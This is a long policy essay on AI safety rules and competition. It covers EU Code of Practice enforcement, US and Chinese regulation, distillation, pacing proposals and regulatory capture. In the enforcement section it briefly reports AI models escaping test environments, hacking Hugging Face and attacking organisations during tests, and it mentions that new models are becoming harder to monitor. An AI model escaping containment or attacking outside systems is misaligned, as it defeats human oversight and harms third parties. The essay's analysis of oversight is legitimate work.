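Independent evaluators must normally test the model too, with access to the version that has the fewest safeguards. If the company searches early, through a step such as a public call open for 20 business days, and still cannot find qualified evaluators, it can go ahead without them. It must then treat their absence as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

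The company sends the AI Office a Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. The report contains the test results, the company's reasons for considering the risks acceptable, and any available reports from outside evaluators. The company can send the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it immediately sends an interim version containing those reasons. The company must normally update the report for its most capable models at least every six months.

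This step differs most from aviation. The AI Office receives the report but does not have to approve it before the company starts selling.

After release, the company must monitor the model and report serious incidents. The deadline runs from the day it learns that its model was involved:

| Type of incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
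| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The developer must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of doing so.

### Models that are "similarly safe or safer"

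A signatory can do without outside evaluators, six-monthly updates and a public summary of the report if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the company must know the reference model in detail and foresee no materially different danger from the new one. The new model must also score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from small gains that do not materially increase the risk.

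The exemption works somewhat like the rules for derivative aircraft. A reference model must normally have gone through the full assessment. But a model that was on the market before the chapter appeared in July 2025 can also serve, even though its developer never assessed it under the Code. This gives established developers with such a model an advantage over newcomers, who have none of their own. The advantage is small at the frontier, because new models that compete there are usually much more capable than anything released before that date.

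The exemption is stricter than the competitor clauses in some companies' frameworks. A company cannot use a rival's model as its reference if it has reason to believe the model's risks are unacceptable. The company would also need the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and enough other information to assess it fully.

A separate exemption does make a developer's security duties depend on its rivals. The chapter's security duties do not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. The exemption makes some sense because a thief gains little from stealing a model when a better one is free, but it applies whether or not the free model's developer did any safety work. If a company outside the Code published the weights of a powerful enough model, signatories could drop the Code's security measures for any weaker model.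 Chinese developers publish models that are only months behind the best, so this could happen soon after a signatory releases a model.

### Signatories, partial signatories and absentees

In September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. It had listed 28 in April, but none of the eight companies no longer on the list was a leading developer. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the large Chinese developers, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, were not on the list.

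| Developer | Legal duty | Evidence it owes | Likely scrutiny | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google (signed everything) | Articles 53 and 55 | The frameworks, reports and records that the Code describes | Mainly checks on whether they follow the Code | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| xAI (signed the safety chapter) | The same | The Code's evidence on safety; its own evidence on transparency and copyright | Checks against the Code on safety, and more questions about the rest | The same |
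| Meta (has not signed) | The same for any model with systemic risk that it offers in the EU | Its own proof that its methods are adequate | More requests for information and for access to its models | The same |
| Alibaba and DeepSeek (not on the list) | The same for any model with systemic risk that they offer in the EU | Their own proof that their methods are adequate | The same as for Meta in principle, though harder to carry out if a company has few staff or assets in Europe | The same, though possibly harder to collect |

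The Commission set out the differences in scrutiny in guidelines it issued in July 2025. It warned companies that have not signed the Code to expect more requests, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply. It also suggested that these companies compare their measures with the Code's and explain any gaps. The AI Act lets the Commission consider a signatory's commitments when it sets a fine, so signing might reduce the amount.

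### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. It can demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. These measures can include taking a model off the market. Refusing a request for information is enough for a fine, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

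The office has few people to use these powers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff in July. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a New York Times figure of about 40 for the office's AI safety unit. Working 1,700 hours a year each, 36 people would need more than three years to match the 200,000 hours that the FAA spent certifying the Boeing 787. An AI model has no physical parts to examine, but the unit has to supervise several companies that release new models every few months.

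On 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. Those with systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler, a partner at a firm that represents AI providers in the EU, took the requests as a sign that the office expects companies to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

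The first inquiry into specific incidents concerns OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post.

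The Commission had asked both companies for information by 9 October, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that it asked because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient. In November it requested further information. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

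On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission had only requested information and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

### Old models, internal use and models kept out of Europe

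If a model was on the EU market before 2 August 2025, its provider has until 2 August 2027 to bring it into compliance with the Act. Newer models must comply from launch.

The Commission's guidelines may extend this advantage to updated models. They treat everything a company develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, in a passage quoted in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). (Pre-training is the first major stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data.) A company might therefore argue that it can keep improving an old model under the later deadline, while a rival's new model with the same abilities has to comply at once.

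That would resemble the advantage Boeing gets from the 737's old certificate, but it would end in 2027 and help only a developer whose current models are still built on an old pre-training run.

A model that a company uses only internally is harder to classify. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but the guidelines count a model's life from the start of pre-training and require continuous risk assessment throughout it. The safety chapter covers a model's development and use as well as its sale. However, a company has to submit a Model Report only when it puts the model on the market, so it may never have to submit one for a model it keeps internal.

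This uncertainty affects the case against OpenAI and Anthropic. Sources told Bloomberg that the breaches could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute that the Act extends that far, because the models were still being tested. The exemption would be harder to invoke for a model already on sale in Europe, and one of the two models that attacked Hugging Face was OpenAI's flagship.

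If the lawyers are right, the rules largely don't cover the danger in Gan's model, which arises before any sale. A company could also use an unreleased model to speed up its own research without sending the AI Office the evidence required for a model on sale.

Finally, a company can keep a model out of Europe. Meta did this in 2024 with versions of its Llama models that could process images. It blamed unpredictable European regulation, although the dispute was mainly about data protection. A company that withholds a model gives up its European sales, so it gains nothing in Europe by doing less assurance, though it may gain elsewhere.

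The duty can also pass to another business that builds the model into a product for sale in the EU. The guidelines treat that business as the model's provider if the developer has clearly excluded the EU. It would then have to supply evidence about a model it did not train and may not fully understand.

### Is the Code competitively neutral?

The Commission can reasonably argue that the Code does not put signatories at a disadvantage. Companies with systemic-risk models on the EU market have the same legal duties and face the same maximum fine whether or not they sign. Signing reduces their paperwork, which gives them a reason to join. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) calls the Code a powerful incentive for developers to adopt measurably safer practices. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the Code may also influence what other countries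 expect of developers.

Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. He also warned that it would hold back the development of frontier AI models in Europe and hurt European companies that build on them.

Kaplan had a point that the Code goes beyond the Act. Article 55 requires companies to test their models but does not say that outsiders must take part, while the Code's safety chapter normally requires independent evaluators. He was also right that signing leaves some legal uncertainty, since a company could follow the whole Code and still breach the Act. But Meta, which did not sign, also faces uncertainty because it has to satisfy the same law without an agreed list of measures.

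Whether every developer has the same duty depends largely on what the AI Office accepts from companies that have not signed the Code. If it accepts less than the Code requires, Meta could save the cost of outside tests and detailed reports while Anthropic, Google and OpenAI pay for them. If it insists on equivalent work, as Mätzler's account suggests, Meta gains little by refusing to sign, but the Code is then close to compulsory, which supports Kaplan's complaint. The AI Office has not published a decision on a non-signatory that would show which standard it applies.

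A signatory can also gain by doing less than the others, because each company judges its own risks. Three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers warned in an open letter, described by Uuk, that the most demanding obligations depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about test results and the computing power used in training. Until it can, a company that tests superficially or sets a high limit on acceptable risk may pass as easily as a more careful one.

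Early enforcement could add to the problem. OpenAI and Anthropic came under scrutiny after disclosing their own incidents. It is sensible to investigate such serious breaches, and the Code states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. But if the AI Office learns of incidents mainly from companies' own disclosures, a company that doesn't disclose an incident may avoid an investigation.

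The fines are probably too small to remove the incentive to cut assurance. In the earlier two-developer example, a company gained 23 by being the only one to cut assurance, while the maximum fine, 3% of its sales of 70, would be 2.1. Cutting would still be profitable even if the AI Office caught it every time.

Taking the model off the European market would be a much stronger penalty. It would deter the company in the example if Europe's market share exceeded the earlier threshold of 33%, or about 31% with the maximum fine added. For a developer for which Europe's share is smaller, the rules' effect depends more on concern for reputation, fear of liability, or similar requirements elsewhere.

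## Can national AI rules hold when foreign rivals are not bound?

A threat to close a market deters only companies that sell there. A government considering strict AI rules may therefore worry that a foreign developer will avoid the rules and still compete with companies that comply. Competition between governments can loosen standards in this way, but it has also led to stricter ones.

### The Delaware, California and Brussels effects

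An American company can incorporate in any state, wherever it does business. Delaware has attracted most of the largest public companies, and critics say it did so with laws that favour managers over shareholders. In 1974 the legal scholar William Cary called this a "race for the bottom". If AI followed the same pattern, developers would move to the country with the lightest safety duties, and other countries would relax their own duties to keep developers from leaving.

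The political scientist David Vogel described the opposite pattern, the "California effect", in *Trading Up* (1995). California set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States. Manufacturers built cleaner cars to sell there, and then had less reason to resist the same limits elsewhere. German carmakers that exported to America later supported stricter limits in Europe. The effect needs a large, rich market with strict rules, and compliance must cost little compared with the sales at stake. It works best for rules about the product itself, because a government can't easily check at the border how a foreign company made it.

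Anu Bradford, a law professor, named the "Brussels effect" in 2012. The EU can change what companies do worldwide without persuading any other government, because companies that must meet its rules in Europe often find it cheaper to follow them everywhere. Bradford gives five conditions, which frontier AI meets unevenly:

| Condition | How well it holds for frontier AI in Europe |
|---|---|
| The market is too valuable to give up | Well for companies that sell there, but poorly for a developer that gives its model away |
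| The authority can enforce its rules | The AI Office has strong powers but few staff |
| The rules are stricter than those elsewhere | Yes, compared with American rules |
| Companies cannot escape by moving | Yes, because the duties apply wherever a company has its headquarters |
| Separate versions for each region are costly | True of training and testing, but a company can easily vary filters and release dates |

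In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) examined the EU's AI plans before the law passed. They distinguished a *de facto* effect, in which companies change their products outside the EU, from a *de jure* effect, in which other governments adopt similar rules. They thought both effects were likely for parts of the EU's rules, and expected the EU to have more influence than the US or China.

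Later evidence is mixed. Most leading American developers signed the EU's Code of Practice, and a company that has tested a model for Europe already has the results for every other market. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also puts extra safety duties on models trained with very large amounts of computing power. But Meta kept some models out of Europe, which shows that a developer can release different models in different markets. In September 2026 every G20 member backed an American approach that favours existing regulators over new AI watchdogs, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026).

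In the earlier two-developer example, a company that cut assurance alone gained 23, mostly by releasing sooner and taking its rival's customers, and a regulator had to control access to a third of the market to remove that gain. If the required work cost the same but delayed nothing, cutting it would win no customers. The company would then gain only 3, and losing access to slightly more than 6% of the market would be enough to deter it. A single large state might therefore be able to make developers everywhere write reports, but it would find it much harder to make them delay releases.

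### What American and Chinese law requires

American developers of frontier models have binding safety duties mainly under state law. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. China has regulated generative AI services since August 2023.

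| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | China's rules on generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only if annual revenue is above $500 million | Large frontier developers, with a similar revenue threshold | Companies that offer generative AI services to the public in mainland China |
| Main hazards | Catastrophes, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control | Similar catastrophes | Banned political content, discrimination, breaches of privacy and other rights, unreliable answers |
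| Main evidence | A published safety framework, and a report with each new model | A published safety framework | A security assessment with test results |
| Check before launch | None; the company publishes its own account | None | The regulator reviews services that could influence public opinion |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours | The provider must stop illegal output, correct the model and report it |
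| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Suspension of the service, and fines under other laws |

Chinese developers have assurance duties, and in one respect theirs are closer to aviation's than any in the United States, because a company must normally satisfy an authority before it launches a public chatbot in China. A Chinese standards committee's 2024 technical requirements are also unusually precise. The company must write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample of 1,000 must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

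These tests cover different hazards from California's and reveal little about whether a model could escape human control or help an expert make a pathogen. China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025) discusses such dangers, but companies do not have to follow it. The 2023 rules also exempt a company that develops a model without offering it to the public in China, so they don't cover a model that a laboratory uses only internally or publishes only for users abroad.

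American state law may not reach Chinese developers either. By the earlier estimate, DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of California's threshold. A law could cover efficient developers by adding a second test. For example, the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million.

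The federal government has put more effort into limiting state AI laws than into replacing them. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept them. Parekh (2026) points out in *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that an executive order cannot repeal a state law and that the states kept legislating. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but a federal AI law would still normally need Trump's signature.

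The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. All six companies that signed are American, so even a binding version would need new wording to cover Alibaba or DeepSeek.

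### Models that cross borders without approval

A European airline cannot add a Chinese airliner to its fleet until EASA approves the design. Many Chinese AI developers, by contrast, publish their models' weights for anyone to download, so an American company can be running a new model on its servers within hours of release, and no authority keeps a register of these copies.

In November 2026 the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China published a seven-month joint investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The investigation examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool. It found that companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American ones, and that the United States has no open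 model that competes at the same price and performance.

Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 conversations a day with guests and hosts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Bot Mutiny adds that neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had a contract with any Chinese developer or had paid one.

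This undermines the market access condition that worked in the two-developer example. If Alibaba earns nothing from Airbnb's use of Qwen, an American sales ban costs Alibaba nothing. A regulator can still impose duties on Airbnb or its hosting company, but Airbnb did not train the model and may know little about how Alibaba tested it. Such duties also depend on users knowing which model they are using, and the House Homeland Security Committee warns that a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing its origin.

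The chairs compare this with Huawei, whose cheap equipment spread through rural American telephone networks despite a congressional warning in 2012. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace Chinese equipment. The chairs recommend that the government find out which models are in use and build an American alternative. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that they also want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Such a ban would shrink the market for Chinese models without giving their developers a way to earn access through better assurance. In that respect it resembles Trump's condition that Bombardier build its jets in America.

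The report's evidence on safety is strongest for cyberattacks. In September 2026 an American developer found that the newest open model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete software exploits on its own. The model performed about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged five months earlier to be too dangerous for general release. Because the Zhipu model's weights are public, someone can remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars of computing power. The committee also cites public reports that an attacker used a DeepSeek model to break into several South Korean banks.

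But these dangers come from publishing weights, and an American company that published an equally capable model would create them too. The investigation also examined only three companies closely, and it was written to show that the trend threatens national security. Its evidence that Chinese models are in commercial use is stronger than its evidence of how much less safe they are than American ones.

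The gap may narrow for commercial reasons. According to the committee, some Chinese developers now require large commercial users to negotiate a separate licence, and the Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. A developer that charges American customers would lose those sales if it were barred from the market, so a market access condition would again give it some reason to comply.

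### How much does distillation explain?

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. A developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects its answers, and trains its own model to answer similarly. This can cost far less than working out independently how to produce such answers. Developers often distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The technique is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

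Copying matters for assurance because a company can copy a model's abilities without copying the work of making it safe. The leader pays to develop, test and protect the model, while a follower can train on its useful answers and leave out its refusals.

The House Homeland Security Committee concludes that much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities extracted from American models, and that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect those models' outputs. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation. Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique during talks that July. Reuters reported in November that an unnamed American official considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had caught up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers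 called it one factor among several.

The published numbers do not show how much DeepSeek gained from distillation, the practice of training on another model's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only 150,000 to DeepSeek. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, DeepSeek's would total 300 million tokens, about one fifty-thousandth of what it used to train V3. But even a small set of excellent answers can be valuable late in training, when a model learns how to reason and use tools. DeepSeek may also have distilled other companies' models, or used accounts that Anthropic didn't find.

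How much American developers would lose by slowing down depends partly on how much Chinese companies rely on distillation, or training their models on the outputs of leading ones. If they rely on it heavily, they would slow down too once they had caught up, because they would have less to copy. If they can make most of the progress themselves, they could overtake a leader that waits. People who attribute most of China's progress to distillation therefore have less reason to fear a long American slowdown, although they often favour moving fast.

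### Slowing American companies first

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the industry might have to pace development to give society time to prepare (Axios, 2026, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*).

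The open letter from frontier lab employees binds nobody, in America or abroad. It would help with foreign rivals mainly by leading to ways to verify that another country's developers are keeping to an agreement. OpenAI endorsed the effort as a company. Supporters quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* argue that pacing AI development will need cooperation between companies and eventually between governments, and that the groundwork must come first.

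Anthropic then drafted a bill, and Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October 2026. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would not have required evaluators to hold a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also have overridden some state laws. The Next Web reported that Anthropic called that passage "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. A law like this could keep a foreign company's paid service out of the United States, but a court order could not recall weights that Americans had already downloaded. If the law also overrode state laws, it would reduce American developers' duties without adding any for their foreign competitors.

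The principles that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published in November are stricter on each point that critics attacked. Government agencies, or third parties they license, would test frontier models. An agency could block a training run as well as a release, and Parekh notes that it could do so without an imminent risk. In passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei also says that a federal law should mainly set a minimum that states can exceed, and that complying with it should not protect a company from being sued.

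Amodei intends the principles to guide state and foreign laws too, with the California and New York laws as starting points. This would be a *de jure* effect, in which other governments adopt the rules. It could cover developers in Europe, Canada or Japan if their governments agreed. Chinese developers would be covered only when they sold in those markets, unless China also adopted the rules.

One of the principles would limit how quickly companies can use AI to improve AI. A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If an American company were six months ahead of a Chinese competitor and each wait delayed it by a full 90 days, it would lose its lead after two generations of models. The actual loss would probably be smaller because its researchers could keep working with older models, but the size of the lead would still matter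 a great deal. Amodei believes American companies are far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. The House chairs partly disagree because they think China has already caught up in some areas, such as cyberattacks.

### Export controls and a deal with China

Amodei would preserve the lead by slowing China down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he proposed that democratic countries first agree on common standards and limits for their own companies, then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. In the same essay, he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei also backed three bills in November to tighten chip controls.

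Export controls on chips could help protect safety assurance in America, even though they do not require Chinese developers to test anything. With the controls in place, American companies could spend time on assurance with less risk of falling behind Chinese rivals. How well the controls work depends partly on smuggling and on Chinese companies' ability to rent chips in other countries. Amodei wants the government to stop both.

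The controls may also make an agreement harder to reach. China's commerce ministry dismissed the September essay as a Cold War script (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026). Earlier that month, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster accused the United States of using safety limits to assert control over AI, and singled out Anthropic (The Star, *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members*, 2026). China has a commercial interest in saying this, but the complaint is understandable when the same proposal calls for China to slow down and is meant to keep it behind.

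Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, accepts that China will not agree to a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Salib therefore wants the United States to threaten to hold China back, and offer to drop the threat if both countries agree to slow down. This would give China a reason to negotiate regardless of how much its developers sell in America. But the offer works only if China believes the United States would keep its side of the deal.

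An agreement with China would also be hard to verify. Amodei wants AI companies to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and calls this the key to checking any promise to slow down. Anthropic has begun admitting such evaluators. To check an agreement this way, China would have to let foreigners, or inspectors whom foreigners trust, work inside companies such as Alibaba, and the United States would have to accept the same at its own companies. Both governments treat these companies' secrets as a national security matter. So far they have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

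Amodei still opposes an American pause without China. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reported on 7 December that he would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that includes China. The short delays he proposes for American companies do not depend on China, so he accepts these without Chinese participation but not a halt.

### Britain's planned compact

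On 30 November 2026, British prime minister Andy Burnham announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a wider agreement among countries, the "Manchester Compact", that humans must always keep control of AI. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

China is a G20 member, so the compact could include it, while Amodei's domestic legislation would not. But G20 agreements are not legally binding. Each government would have to write the promises into its own law before a developer had to change anything, and no G20 body could inspect the result or close a market.

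The G20's *AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), which members adopted in September, suggests how far consensus currently goes. China, Russia, the United States and the EU could all support it because it involved little new regulation. An agreement on independent checks would involve much more, particularly for the countries with the leading developers.

Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill. British law would then depend on other countries acting first, much as competitor clauses in companies' safety frameworks make one developer's safeguards depend on another's.

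## Does an equal requirement favour large incumbents?

Small domestic companies usually cannot escape a national rule, although foreign companies may. These small companies may have to do the same assurance work as the market leaders with far less revenue to pay for it.

### The same bill for companies of different sizes

Suppose a rule requires a testing programme that costs €20 million, regardless of how many customers the developer has. That is 2% of revenue for a company that takes in €1 billion a year and 40% for one that takes in €50 million.

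Much assurance work is a fixed cost of this kind. Testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon takes about the same work whether the model will have ten thousand users or a hundred million. Some safeguards cost more as sales grow. A filter that checks every conversation uses computing power each time, so large and small companies bear about the same cost relative to their size.

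Even a competitively neutral rule like this one could put the smaller company out of business. If each company keeps 30% of its revenue as profit before paying for the tests, the larger one's annual profit falls from €300 million to €280 million, while the smaller one goes from a profit of €15 million to a loss of €5 million.

### When a leader gains from a costly rule

A large company may therefore welcome a rule that costs it money. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, first modelled this idea formally. They compared it with predatory pricing, in which a company sells at a loss to drive a competitor out and hopes to recover the money later. Raising a rival's costs is a more believable strategy because it works even if the rival stays in the market. If each unit costs the rival more to make, the rival raises its prices or sells less, and the large company benefits immediately.

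Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the traditional theory concerned variable costs, which rise with output. An early example, from 1968, was a negotiated wage rise in mining. A €20 million test is a fixed cost. It does not raise the cost of serving another customer, which gives a small developer that stays in the market little reason to raise its prices. So the leader gains mainly if the small developer closes or never enters.

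Even then, the gain may not cover the cost of the tests. If the smaller company in the example closes and the leader takes all its customers at the same profit margin, the leader earns another €15 million, which is €5 million less than it paid for its own tests. If two such rivals close, it comes out €10 million ahead.

A leading company that already ran the tests voluntarily would gain as soon as the rule put one rival out of business, because the rule would add nothing to its own costs. This makes motives hard to judge, since a careful company that wants its rivals to stop cutting assurance and a cynical one that wants them out of the market could both support the same law.

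### Europe's data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU began enforcing on 25 May 2018, shows how a broad rule can affect competition. It made handling personal data more expensive and legally riskier. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) tracked which outside technology vendors more than 27,000 leading websites used, for example to show advertisements or measure their audiences.

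In the week after enforcement began, websites' use of these vendors fell by 15% for visitors from the EU. Websites were more likely to keep the largest vendors than smaller ones, and concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%. Most of the increase came from vendors that use personal data. Fewer companies received visitors' data, which was part of what the law's supporters wanted, but the remaining business shifted towards the biggest firms.

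The slides for an earlier version of the study, *Privacy & market concentration* (2020), offer two explanations. Large vendors have more resources for compliance, and websites may prefer them because their products are better. Only the first is an effect of fixed costs. If websites kept their best vendors when they cut back, cheaper compliance would not have helped small vendors much.

Johnson and colleagues also found that the overall changes had faded by the end of 2018, although concentration remained higher among advertising vendors. Their study is good evidence that a common rule can favour large firms, but weaker evidence that the advantage is permanent. The closest parallel in AI would be a bank switching to a well-known developer because it doubts that a small one can keep up with the law.

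### What AI rules cost

For AI, the published estimates cover different laws and different kinds of product, and none of those below comes from a developer's accounts.

Two cost figures for the EU's AI Act appear often. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites up to €400,000 for some systems and an overhead of up to 17% of development costs. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) repeats both, but its references show that the €400,000 comes from a 2024 publication and the 17% dates from 2021, before the Act included any duties for general-purpose models.

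In another estimate, made in 2024, Germany's Federal Statistical Office put the cost of complying with the Act for a "high-risk" system at roughly $600,000 initially and $100,000 a year after that, according to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*. This category covers AI used in sensitive settings, such as screening job applicants, so the estimate is a poor guide to the cost of testing a frontier model.

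Costs like these matter far more to a small project. A bill of €400,000 is 17% of a €2.4 million project, but 0.04% of a €1 billion one.

The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, estimated in its *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) that the strictest requirements then under discussion would cost developers of general-purpose models between 0.07% and 1.34% of their total investment in a model. It called this cost negligible and recommended stronger rules. The highest share is about 19 times the lowest and presumably applies to the cheapest models.

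Rinehart (2025) wrote *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets. Rinehart asked several leading language models to read an early version of the RAISE Act and estimate how many hours of work compliance would take. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in later years.

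Estimates from a language model are weak evidence, and Rinehart regards their wide range as a sign of how unpredictable the law could be. But even the highest estimate, 2,810 hours, which comes from a critic of the bill, is small for a leading developer. At $200 an hour, that would cost $562,000, or 0.11% of annual revenue for a company that makes $500 million a year in sales.

Delays in aircraft certification have been costly, so these estimates could be far too low for a rule that delays a release. A small AI company with one product and little cash may be less able to wait than a large one.

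### Is Anthropic trying to capture its regulator?

Regulatory capture usually means that an industry gains control over the authority meant to regulate it. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, uses the term when a company campaigns for rules its competitors cannot afford. *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei of trying to create a "DMV for AI"* (Kahn, 2026) summarises Sacks's accusation that Anthropic uses fear of AI to win strict rules that only it can easily follow, which would eliminate start-ups and open models.

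Sacks repeated the charge on 30 November, after Amodei published his principles for legislation. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, quote him calling the proposed duties "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially labs with a single family of models. Sacks contrasted them with the many small, customised models that businesses now use. If each model needed its own audit, a company that built 50 might pay for 50 audits.

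The strength of this objection depends on which models the law covers. In October, Sacks criticised the bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress for treating any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a frontier model. He conceded that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts the leading models at about 10²⁷ operations, 100 times the threshold.

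Sacks has a point about fixed thresholds. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train frontier models was growing four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, the leading models would use roughly 100 times as much after three years, and a threshold that once covered only the leaders would also cover many companies behind them.

Amodei had answered the general charge in August, when, Kahn reports, he said that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow frontier companies and help their smaller competitors. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or training spending, or apply only to the most advanced models. He thought that whether regulation leads to capture depends on what the regulation requires.

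This reply is convincing for a law like California's SB 53, whose main duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million. It is less convincing for a threshold of 10²⁵ operations with no revenue test. The proposed waiting period before a much stronger model can help build its successor would also mostly restrict the leaders and give the companies behind them time to catch up. But rules that slowed every company equally would preserve Anthropic's position.

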